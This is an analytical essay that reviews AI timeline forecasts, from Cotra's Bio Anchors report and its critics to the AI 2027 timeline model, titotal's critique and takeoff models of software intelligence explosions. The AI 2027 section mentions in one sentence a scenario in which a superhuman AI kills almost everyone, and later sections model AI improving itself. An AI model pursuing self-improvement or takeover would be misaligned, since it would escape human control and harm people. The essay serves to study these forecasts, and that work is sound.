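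Researchers later found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. On easy tasks, they have already found most of the ways to reduce the computation needed. That is why algorithms improved much faster for building the world's most capable AI, which is hard, than for matching AlexNet, which was easy by 2019.

An improvement of 200% a year means that the computation needed halves about every 7.6 months. The image-classifier study estimated a halving time of 16 months, about twice as long, and Cotra's adjustment roughly doubled that to 32 months. Without her adjustment, the date in the twelve-orders example would have been four to seven years earlier, though still too late. Her reasons for the adjustment were plausible but moved the forecast in the wrong direction, as did the reasons some forecasters gave for expecting low scores on Cybench.

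### Why the sensitivity analysis didn't catch it

Cotra examined her model's sensitivity, at least informally, by discussing which inputs mattered most and giving readers an interactive version where they could change the inputs. The model still gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2030, a date close to the median in many current forecasts.

The twelve-orders example suggests why. In the version that reaches 2050, changing the halving time for algorithms from 2 years to 3.5 moves the date by only about five years. But the true halving time was far outside that range, and using it moves the date by 14 years. The anchors span about 20 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to about 50 years. Anyone comparing those 50 years with the five would have concluded that the anchors deserved the attention, and most critics did concentrate on them.

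The result of a sensitivity analysis depends on how far the modeller varies each input. Cotra's least-researched input had a narrow range when it should have had one of the widest, so Hobbhahn's complaint about fixed rates was nearly right. Alexander thinks that if Cotra had given these rates probability distributions, a formal analysis might have shown that they were crucial and assigned more probability to an early date.

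The anchors turned out to matter much less. Alexander reports that removing all of them except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the very high and very low anchors cancel out. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) finds this defence unconvincing. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, or tiny worms, and the paper argues that Cotra should have realised from this that the number was meaningless. By analogy, if an economist forecast growth of 2.5% while allowing a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance that aliens arrive with new technology, a prime minister would not be reassured to hear that the two extremes cancel out.

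That was a fair reason to trust the report less in 2020, but it doesn't explain the error, because the forecast would have been about as late without the worms.

### Were the critics right?

Yudkowsky was probably right that the date was too late, but his main reason has not come true. He expected a new approach to overtake the one Cotra was extrapolating. In Alexander's judgement, no such shift had happened by February 2026, and most of the improvement since 2020 had come from more computation and from algorithms that used it more efficiently. Yudkowsky had also suspected that enlarging GPT-style models would stop helping not far beyond GPT-3, whereas developers kept getting better results from much larger training runs. And he didn't expect much from mixture-of-experts, a technique that divides a network into specialised parts, but it later became one of the methods that the Chinese company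 DeepSeek used to cut its costs. (He had added that if the technique did succeed, it would illustrate his point about cheaper methods.)

People disagree about whether a new approach did arrive. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models do more computation before they answer. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that this is the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 with much less extra training computation than earlier generations had needed. A commenter replied that the technique provided about two years of progress at almost no cost but soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it doesn't alter the long-run trend much. Alexander also thinks the change was too small to explain a twenty-year error.

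Yudkowsky's reasoning was partly vindicated in two other ways. Alexander points out that Yudkowsky needed only one of two things to happen before 2050. Either the existing approach would succeed quickly, or people would have time to invent a better one. The first now looks likely. Yudkowsky had also singled out the halving time of two to three years as implausible. It implied that algorithms had become only about 50 times more efficient since 2006, so researchers with 2006 methods and 50 times the computation should have been able to match any AI of 2021. He thought this was plainly false, because 2006 methods could not make good use of so much computation. This specific, checkable objection to the input that failed was a better reason to doubt the report than Platt's rule or the failures of earlier forecasters.

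Nostalgebraist was right that a complicated model can depend on one or two inputs, but treated Moore's Law as the most important one. Alexander thinks transformative AI will probably arrive before the limits of Moore's Law matter.

Hobbhahn's median of 2036 is much closer to current forecasts than Cotra's, but several of his inputs were also wrong. He assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed every 1.3 to 1.6 years, an improvement of only about 50% to 70% a year. He partly offset this by assuming that AI would need about thirty times less computing power, relative to the brain, than Cotra had. He also expected hardware to improve more slowly than she did, but later withdrew this assumption because he had overlooked the more efficient, less precise arithmetic that AI chips now use. A model can therefore produce a plausible date even when some of its inputs are wrong,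 and a critic can improve the date without finding the model's main fault.

Some people suspect that Cotra fitted her inputs to a date that already seemed reasonable. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argued that an institution that commissions a 169-page report will tend to get a conclusion that doesn't shock it, so if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. Nobody has shown that she started from the date. The close match between the model and her personal view is compatible with that suspicion, but also with her simply believing her model. She had very few studies of algorithmic progress to choose from, and she openly described the step where she used her own judgement.

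Alexander warns that ignoring such models because of this error would be another case of the safe uncertainty fallacy. People who dismissed the report in 2020 as speculative mostly went on assuming that AI was further away than Cotra thought. Her model was wrong because it predicted AI too late, so it was closer to current forecasts than their assumption was.

### A date that has not arrived

In August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. She attributed the change mainly to further thought and discussion, and less to events. None of the changes she listed was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. She too therefore moved the date in what now seems the right direction without correcting the least accurate input. Alexander assumes her median is even earlier today.

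The case against the 2020 forecast is strong but indirect. Measurements have shown that some of its inputs were wrong, but not that the corrected date of 2030 is right. Alexander observes that the corrected date matches what forecasters now expect, but this is weak support because those forecasters have seen the same measurements. If the true compute requirement is much higher than twelve orders of magnitude, transformative AI could still arrive late even with faster growth.

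In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky asked for evidence against his belief that Open Philanthropy had held bad timelines and let them control its funding. One commenter tried to work out what it would take for his forecasts to beat Cotra's. The commenter took 2028 to 2030 as Yudkowsky's implied median, based on his bet and a remark on Twitter, and about 2056 as Cotra's median for an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy alone. On this comparison, Yudkowsky's forecast will have been closer if such an AI arrives before 2037, and Cotra's if it doesn't. The commenter put the chance of its arriving by then at about 55%. Yudkowsky objected that he had mostly been saying that nobody knew.

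Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, replied that he now puts the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%. In 2021 he had put the chance by 2036 at 10% or more. He doubted that a better forecast would have led to better decisions, because even a 10% chance had seemed enough to justify urgent action, and he had already spent much of his time planning for AI within three, five or ten years. According to another reply, the organisation had put extra effort into scenarios where AI came early because its staff thought they could do more good in them.

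## The AI 2027 timeline model and its authors' adjustments

In 2020 Cotra's model and her own forecast gave nearly the same date, so we can't tell from Bio Anchors whether her judgement would have been more accurate than the model. *AI 2027*, a scenario released in April 2025, came with both a model's date and a different date that its forecasters believed. In the scenario, an AI company automates its programming early in 2027 and has AI far beyond human ability within about a year. In one of the two endings, the AI kills almost everyone. Kokotajlo led the project, and Lifland built much of its timeline model.

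Both thought 2027 was one of the most likely single years, but their medians were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists several newspapers that compared the old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated how much the authors had changed their minds.

### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would first have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as AI that could use 5% of the company's computing power to run thirty times as many agents as the company has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the best engineer.

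Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extrapolates the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% success, measured by how long they take people. The best public model had a horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, and they estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic's median estimate of the horizon needed was 250 working hours, or about six weeks, and Lifland's was 20,000 hours, or ten years.

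The AI 2027 timeline model gives similar weights to two growth curves, and 10% to a third on which progress slows. On the first curve, every doubling takes 4.5 months. On the second, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so n doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months.

| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
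|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hours (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20,000 hours (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The model added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better AI internally than they release. It also shortened the timeline by assuming that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. With inputs drawn at random from Lifland's ranges, the median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027.

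Lifland put more weight on a second method, which starts from the date when AI matches the best human experts on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems that also appeared in the 2025 forecasting survey. It then adds time for what the test leaves out, such as handling very large codebases and working without a score to check against. Lifland's medians for these gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated a total of about 75 months. They allowed 18 months for learning to work without outside feedback, where Lifland allowed six. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* explains why they think AI could master the test and still be far from replacing a company's engineers.

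The median date from this method was December 2028 with Lifland's inputs and 2032 with FutureSearch's. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that forecasters who list the gaps AI must cross have repeatedly found new gaps after AI crossed the old ones. It also includes the reply that earlier tests were more obviously far from what a superhuman coder would need. Lifland had also allowed 5.5 months for gaps he hadn't thought of.

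### A curve that always reaches infinity

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the model's equations and code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The critique focused on the curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings take only 45 months in total (4.5 ÷ 0.1), so the time horizon becomes infinite at the end of 2028 whatever its starting value.

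Suppose the best AI of March 2025 had a horizon of 15 billionths of a second instead of 15 minutes. It would then need 36 more doublings to reach Lifland's ten years. At a constant 4.5 months each, these would add more than 13 years, but on the curve with shrinking doubling times they add only eight months. A Reddit user ran the full simulation with that absurd starting point and still got a median of 2035, with 2026 among the most likely dates. Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the probability that growth is already accelerating, because the case for acceleration is stronger at long horizons. That is reasonable, but it means the model produces sensible results only if the user adjusts one input by hand after changing another.

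Lifland and Jurkovic argued that someone who can do a one-month task needs few new skills to do a two-month task. titotal doubted this, because an amateur can get through a week's job by following tutorials but needs experience for a year's job, and AI has fewer examples of long tasks to learn from. Lifland and Jurkovic also argued that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this would make progress look faster than it was, and Lifland dropped the argument.

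titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The data therefore couldn't justify the authors' choice of curve, nor could they rule it out.

The authors' near-term extrapolation has held up well. In May 2026, 14 months after the model's starting point, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% success. Without allowing for AI speeding up research, the shrinking curve gives 2.9 hours for that month and the constant curve gives 2.2. METR's long-run doubling time of about seven months, which titotal thought a safer basis than the recent rate, gives one hour. However, METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, and a single measurement can't distinguish 2.2 hours from 2.9. The most important disagreement therefore remains open, because the two curves give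 dates three years apart for Lifland's superhuman coder.

In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026), Lifland admits that he chose the 10% crudely, because it seemed "roughly reasonable". For a later model, he estimated how much harder various jumps in task length were without checking the growth rate his estimates implied, then fitted the curve to them. He also raised his probability of accelerating growth from 45% to about 90%. He thinks forecasters will have to rely on intuition this way until they agree on a trend to extrapolate.

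### Where the text and the code differed

The write-up describes a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores that reaches expert-level performance in 2026. The simulation instead drew the date from a range that each forecaster had chosen, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first called the write-up false on this point, then withdrew the charge after finding the ranges in one of its tables, but still thought it misled readers. Kokotajlo and Alexander had also shared a graph of the scenario's predicted time horizons, but the model had not produced it. The caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, while the code used 10%. Lifland agreed that the graph did not represent the model.

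Using the fitted curve would still have required judgement, because the authors had guessed the highest score AI could reach. When titotal let the data determine that maximum, the fit implied that scores had almost stopped rising. titotal didn't believe this either, and by the end of 2025 the best score had nearly doubled.

A different part of the code contained an outright error. In the model, AI's help with research grows steadily until the superhuman coder arrives. If AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, the authors intended the halfway figure to be 1.87. The code gave 3.06 because it didn't subtract 1 before interpolating and add it back afterwards. The authors disclosed the mistake in December 2025 and estimated it made the model's median about nine months too early.

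titotal had come close to finding it. Running the formula backwards implied that AI research in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI's help was worth only 3–30%. In the formula the authors had intended, the speed never falls below its level without AI, so most of this discrepancy disappears. titotal concluded that the equation was unjustified but didn't identify the slip. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they hadn't looked closely at this part of the critique, which mostly concerned a version they had since revised, and that the speedup seemed reasonable intuitively. A comparison with past data was a better check than their sense of what was reasonable.

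### The case for a "least bad" model

Lifland and Kokotajlo awarded titotal $500 for finding the mistakes and agreed to correct the write-up. They still thought that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. They would have preferred a model with more evidence for each part, but said that this would mean leaving out factors that clearly matter. Leaving a factor out is also a guess about its effect. For example, a plain extrapolation of time horizons assumes that AI will never speed up AI research more than it already does.

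The authors called their model the "least bad" one available. Publishing it let others see where the dates came from, criticise the model or build a better one. titotal accepted rough models as an exercise, but objected to presenting them as rigorous research when some readers were basing life decisions on them. titotal also advised making plans that would work under many timelines. One reader of the exchange thought the authors had blurred two kinds of evidence. If well-informed people choose inputs that feel right, the result mainly shows what those people believe, which is worth knowing but is different from extending a measured trend. In December 2025 the authors added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

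But the model also changed two of its authors' forecasts, in opposite directions. According to the AI Futures Project's record of their past forecasts, Kokotajlo moved his median for human-level AI from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because the second method persuaded him. Lifland moved his from 2035 to 2032 after early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he had expected.

### Lifland's later date

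In April 2025 all the forecasters adjusted the model's median date for a superhuman coder, and all of them made it later.

| Forecaster | Time-horizon method | RE-Bench method | All-things-considered forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | not used | 2032 | 2033 |

Lifland suspected that the model was confused or missing something, and other ways of forecasting mostly gave him later dates. After a reader, Peter Johnson, suggested changes, Lifland revised the model in May and published the new version in June. The RE-Bench method's median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest single change was to account better for improvements getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Both this flaw and the interpolation error, which was found later, had made the date too early. In December 2025 Lifland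 wrote that his own 2030 forecast now looked "more right" than the model's December 2028.

This is good evidence for his override. He published it before anyone found the errors, and they were in the direction he suspected. But he hadn't identified either error, and nobody knows yet when a superhuman coder will arrive. He was judging his forecast against a newer model that he had helped build.

A similar instinct had misled him before. In 2021 his median for transformative AI was about 2060, and he discounted early forecasts because he thought people who expect AI soon are more likely to go into AI safety. A year later he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two tests. By April 2025 he had moved his median for human-level AI to 2031 in five steps, each to an earlier date. Someone who generally distrusts early dates will be right whenever a model's date is too early, so one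 success doesn't show that they can tell a faulty model from a sound one.

### A later model and earlier forecasts

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model that moved the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031, using median inputs and accelerating time horizons. About two years of the roughly five-year delay came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. Slower growth in computing power and staff added a year, as did counting the computing power that experiments use. Changes to other inputs added the last year. The group said that these improvements to the model had changed its views more than any new evidence about AI had. A sensitivity analysis of the old model would have missed much of the change.

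The new model's main milestone was automated coding, which is easier to reach than a superhuman coder. Lifland moved his median for it from late 2030 to mid-2032. He said he was adjusting by less than in April because the new model was better tested. If his April estimate of "2030" meant the middle of that year, both adjustments were about 18 months, but the second was about a third of the remaining wait, compared with two-fifths for the first. For AI that matches top human experts at nearly everything, however, his estimate was 18 months earlier than the model's, because the model left out the automation of chip research and the wider economy.

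Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides. Then coding agents improved faster than either he or Lifland had expected. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland's new median was earlier than the model's late-2030 output, which he had adjusted to a later date three months before.

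Part of Kokotajlo's change came from intuition, which he applied by changing an input to the timeline model. A new AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him so much that he cut his estimate of the time horizon needed for automated coding from three years to one. At his doubling time of four months, that alone brings the date forward by about six months. The shift is part of the model's output rather than an override of it, so measuring the role of intuition only by the gap between the two published dates would miss it.

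### Three methods that agree

The August 2026 version estimates the effective compute required for automated coding in three ways. The AI Futures Project kept time horizons and added coding uplift, as in Kokotajlo's 21-month calculation, and the leading AI company's revenue. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points that AI gained on an index of general ability. The forecasters expect that growth to slow, and they guess how much a company will be earning when it first automates its coding. They added the new methods partly because nobody knows what time horizon automated coding requires, and because disagreements about accelerating growth in time horizons shift the date so much. In doing so, they conceded much of titotal's complaint about the first method, although Lifland still expects time horizons to grow at an accelerating rate.

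All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was "struck" by this because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and the agreement made him slightly more confident. The group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views. Lifland had seen the results of a simplified uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs.

The three methods' agreement is stronger evidence when their errors are less correlated. Suppose each method's date has an error with a standard deviation of two years. Averaging the three dates cuts this to about 1.2 years if the errors are independent, but only to about 1.9 years if the correlation between each pair is 0.8, in which case the second and third methods add very little accuracy.

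The correlation is probably high. The methods estimate the required effective compute differently but share the rest of the model, including its forecast of how fast effective compute will grow. If that forecast is too high, all three dates will be too early. The inputs for every method also come from the same forecasters, who influence one another. Kokotajlo set his uplift doubling time at five months, longer than the surveys he cited implied, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher. The trends themselves are also linked, because an AI that codes better will raise the time horizon, the uplift and the revenue together.

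The agreement does show that the forecast no longer depends on the disputed time-horizon curve alone. A stronger test would have different people set the inputs for each method without seeing the others' results. METR's eight-input model, which doesn't use time horizons, comes closer to this because other people built it, but it forecasts a different milestone. The AI Futures Project had published no newer timelines update by late November 2026.

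### Grading the scenario

The authors also check how fast events are moving compared with *AI 2027*. If something that took nine months in the scenario takes a year in reality, the pace is 75%. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. In August they put it at 70–90%, depending on which predictions they counted and how they averaged them.

The result depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. In February, averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, because nearly half of them were about computing power. The authors dropped some older predictions before the August grading, so the rise from 65% may not all be due to faster progress. They judged that the scenario had been right about the rapid automation of coding in early 2026. It was wrong about China having merged its AI projects by now, and its largest numerical error was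 greatly overestimating how many Americans would name AI in a survey of public concerns.

Kokotajlo also uses the pace of progress relative to the scenario to make forecasts. At 75% of the scenario's pace, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. He moved his forecast one month earlier to account for this. The scenario is hardly independent of the model, because it expresses the same forecasters' views. They also grade the progress themselves, although they publish the spreadsheet.

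The grading also complicates Lifland's verdict on his own override. The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. At 70% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive around the start of 2028, well before both the original model's date of December 2028 and Lifland's of 2030. The authors expect slower growth in computing power and research staff to delay it further. But if the pace holds, the original model will have been closer than Lifland's override.

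### Testing an override and its reason

Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in 2026, thought the model's probabilities of automated coding were too confident. He cut the probability that it would arrive by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Under squared-error scoring, the cut will improve his score by 0.13 if automated coding hasn't arrived by then and worsen it by 0.07 if it has, so it helps on average if the true probability is below 65%. One outcome can't show whether it is, and even if the true rate were known to be either 60% or 70%, it would take well over a hundred independent forecasts of this kind to tell which with any confidence.

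Testing the reason for an override can be quicker. Halstead wrote down several considerations, some favouring an earlier date and some a later one, but he made his final adjustment because the result felt too confident, and other people can't check that feeling. Lifland gave the same two reasons in August as in December. One was that shortages of training data might slow progress more than the model assumed, and researchers can look for signs of that well before 2030.

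Lifland's other reason was that the model probably contained unknown mistakes that made its dates too early. This can be tested, because reviewers keep finding mistakes and anyone can record whether each one made the dates too early or too late. The two main faults in the April 2025 model both made its dates too early. In August 2026 the group replaced an approximation in the newer model that was also starting to make its dates too early. Lifland's reason has therefore held up better than his December forecast, which he moved earlier because AI had improved faster than he expected. Readers can judge the two separately because he published his reason along with the date.

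Three mistakes are a small sample, and Lifland's colleagues may have looked harder for mistakes that made the date too early than for ones that made it too late. Still, one plausible cause of the pattern is that modellers overlook obstacles, which makes their dates too early. Karnofsky similarly feared that people evaluating ambitious plans would forget a necessary step. Modellers can also overlook things that speed progress up, and Lifland thinks this model leaves out some of them for the period after AI automates coding.

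## Models of how fast AI could improve itself

The AI 2027 timeline model could produce an infinite time horizon because its authors chose a curve that always reaches infinity. Takeoff models can also reach infinity, but from the more ordinary assumption that better AI does more research, which in turn improves AI. They give the most startling outputs in AI forecasting because a small change in the strength of this feedback loop changes the forecast from slowing progress to explosive growth.

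### A loop that speeds up or fades

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains the loop with an invented company that has a fixed number of chips. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the company can run the AI on half the computation, so the same chips can run two AI researchers.

Suppose doubling the number of AI researchers from two to four takes six papers, and doubling it again takes 18. If each researcher writes one paper a month, the first doubling takes three months and the second takes 4.5. Progress fades because each doubling takes longer than the last. But if one researcher needs two papers for the first doubling, and each later doubling needs only half as many papers again as the one before, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. The times keep shrinking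 at this rate, so the number of AI researchers becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but only in the first do they get harder faster than the workforce grows.

Most takeoff models use a more general form of this, which the economist Charles Jones devised for whole economies. Let A be the level of AI software and L the amount of research labour:

growth rate of A = constant × L^λ × A^(−β)

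λ is the return to more research labour, L. Doubling the workforce multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how much harder ideas become to find, with each doubling of A dividing the pace of a given workforce by 2^β. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L grows in step with A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ/β exceeds 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

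If β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling of A takes 2^(−0.2) times as long as the one before, or about 13% less time. The doubling times add up to 7.7 times the first one, and at that point A is infinite. If λ is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 2^0.2 times as long as the one before, or about 15% more time, and A never becomes infinite.

| λ (with β = 1) | Time to a 1,000-fold gain | Time to a million-fold gain | Time to infinity |
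|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 101 | never |
| 1.0 | 10 | 20 | never |
| 1.2 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 7.7 |

The times in the table are multiples of the first doubling time. If the first doubling of software took six months, the million-fold gain would take under four years in the bottom row and about 50 years in the top row.

Knowing the ratio λ/β exactly is enough to tell whether growth speeds up, but not how sharply, which depends on the difference λ − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 the ratio is still 1.2, yet each doubling takes only 7% less time than the one before, and growth becomes infinite after about 15 times the length of the first doubling instead of 7.7 times.

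### What an infinite answer means

A finite number of chips cannot run infinitely good software. Eth and Davidson point out that signals take time to cross a chip and a given machine can run only a finite number of programs. At the physical limit, more research cannot improve the software, so the ratio must be zero. If the equation gives an infinite answer, the modeller has used it outside the range where it holds.

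A reader who finds an infinite gain absurd is right, but that doesn't show whether the real gain would be fivefold or a millionfold. In the bottom row of the table, the gain goes from a thousandfold to a millionfold in 1.4 times the time the first doubling takes. If software stops improving somewhere in that range, the equation still predicts fairly well when it stops, but the size of the gain depends entirely on a ceiling that the equation leaves out.

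Eth and Davidson expect the ceiling to be far above the first AI that can do all AI research. One reason is that developers already train AI with about 100 times as many operations as a human brain performs by adulthood, so there should be room for AI to learn more efficiently. That argument depends on an estimate of the brain's computation, and Yudkowsky thought nobody could learn anything about AI from such estimates.

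Progress could still be fast with a ratio below 1. In Eth and Davidson's example, the ratio is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 32-fold in ten months before it slows down much. They estimate very roughly that this is about half the yearly improvement in today's best AI systems, which includes gains from new hardware, but the AI being improved would already be able to replace its developers.

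### Davidson's three years

In 2023, Tom Davidson built the loop of AI improving itself into a model of the whole economy for Open Philanthropy, as an extension of Bio Anchors. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that this would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he found anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. He then calculated how quickly developers would achieve that increase.

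| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, roughly calculated | 8 |
| Human investment only, with more of the obstacles included | 12 |
| AI also does part of the research and other work | 5 |
| Median when the inputs vary over their ranges | 3 |

The largest drop, from 12 years to 5, comes from adding the feedback loop. Davidson kept the model's median of three years as his own but widened the range by eye. The middle 80% of outcomes ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years in the model and from 0.3 to 20 in his adjusted estimate. He widened it to allow for sudden jumps in ability that the model couldn't represent, and for delays in training and deploying AI that it left out. Lifland's override, by contrast, moved the date.

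He also guessed that AI would go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in less than a year. He reasoned that AI that could replace researchers would multiply the effort going into software more than tenfold, and that algorithms were already doubling in efficiency about once a year.

### Estimates of the ratio

To estimate λ/β, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. If efficiency doubles twice while cumulative research doubles once, the ratio is 2. Eth and Davidson collect estimates that Epoch AI made for five fields:

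| Field | Central estimate of λ/β |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles called satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of the five, and its ratio has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. They then raise their estimate for two reasons. Developers also improve AI after its main training, which could double the ratio, and software gains new abilities as well as efficiency, which could double it again. Their best guess is between 1 and 4. Both adjustments are rough judgements, and both make an explosion look more likely. Without them, the evidence doesn't show whether the ratio is above or below 1.

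Ho and Whitfill describe problems with their data in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They used the number of published papers on natural language processing to measure the research behind language models, and got a central estimate above 1. But language models also depend on ideas from other fields, such as a way of connecting a network's layers that came largely from computer vision. They then tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and spending on computation from 2022 to 2025. In units of natural logarithms, computation grew by 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. If computation accounts for two-thirds of research input, then input grew by ⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85 = 1.15 a year, and the ratio of efficiency growth to input growth is 1.1 ÷ 1.15, or about 0.96. This measure leaves out what OpenAI learned from academic research. If academic effort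 grew more slowly than OpenAI's, including it would raise the ratio.

Their more basic objection is to the equation itself. Jones wrote it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but takeoff modellers apply it to research labour that grows by orders of magnitude. The equation also treats a smarter AI as equivalent to more copies of the old one, yet even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that struggled to stay on topic, would be of little use.

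A reader of another takeoff model, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, objected to its formal presentation for much the same reason titotal had objected to the AI 2027 model's. Half of the inputs to one of the paper's estimates came from guesses by five AI company employees.

### Bottlenecks

Many people's first reaction to these models is that something will slow AI progress down. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* takes this view, predicting that AI will become reliable at many tasks it now mostly fails, while engineers go on working with software "largely subject to the same constraints". It also predicts that AI won't transform the nature of any field. Mathematics in 2026 looks like a counterexample, but it is weak evidence about bottlenecks in AI research, because mathematicians can check a proof without a factory or a training run.

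The intuition is vague, but modellers have turned it into at least four specific claims.

The simplest model uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes 90% of a job instantaneous and the other 10% takes as long as before, the whole job gets only ten times faster. In general, making a fraction f of the work instantaneous speeds up the whole job by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 2 for half the work and 100 for 99% of it.

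Experiments are a second possible bottleneck. Researchers test ideas by training AI, and a fixed stock of chips limits how much they can train. Ho and Whitfill consider a case where computation keeps its two-thirds share of research input but stops growing. Only the remaining third benefits from more AI labour, so the ratio falls to a third of what it was. That puts all their estimates below 1. The same cut turns Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 into 0.33 to 1.33, which still includes values above and below 1.

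*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a formula that can limit the pace of research however much labour is added. If labour and computation count equally and only labour grows, the pace relative to today is (½L^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where L is labour relative to today and ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, L^ρ approaches zero as labour grows, and the pace can't exceed (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2 the limit is 32 times today's pace, close to the figure of about 30 that the essay gives for an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI. The limit is only 4 times today's pace for ρ = −0.5 and 1,024 times for ρ = −0.1, and there is no limit for ρ = 0. Epoch AI, which raised the objection that computation could be a bottleneck, knew of no good estimate of ρ.

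Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computation that experiments need. If researchers learned to train a system like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. This would keep the loop going only if small experiments remain informative. OpenAI did predict some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the computation. But Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), reports that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most computation to find and test. If that holds, researchers would need increasingly large experiments, which would offset the computation saved by better software.

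Retraining also slows progress, because a company has to train a new AI before it benefits from most improvements, and training can take months. If each doubling required a new three-month run, software could improve at most 16-fold a year, however high λ/β was. Eth and Davidson think companies could use more efficient algorithms to shorten the runs, which would let progress keep accelerating, though less quickly.

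Finally, some research has to happen in sequence. The Jones equation has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that an infinite workforce would finish immediately. Ho and Whitfill argue that even infinitely many copies of a star researcher would get little done in five minutes, because they would be waiting for their experiments.

These calculations support the intuition that progress can't become infinite in an afternoon. They give much less support to the belief that nothing dramatic will happen, since a 30-fold limit would still allow about 30 years of software progress in one year.

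### A model with the bottlenecks left in

Thomas Kwa built METR's eight-input model in about 15 hours, partly to see whether the conclusions of the AI Futures Project's 33-input model would hold under simpler and more cautious assumptions. Kwa applied Amdahl's law to AI research and assumed that AI would approach full automation without ever reaching it. He estimated that AI could do between a quarter and half of the work in January 2026, which implies a speedup by a factor of 1.33 to 2.

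With these assumptions, software can't grow faster than exponentially unless chips or staff do. In most of Kwa's simulations, AI companies still produce between 300 and 3,000 times as much research in 2035 as they do now. Much of that increase comes from computation, which affects research output more than the extra labour does. He expects computation to grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. The model is therefore weak evidence for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. It is better evidence that doubting the feedback loop isn't enough reason to expect a decade of slow progress.

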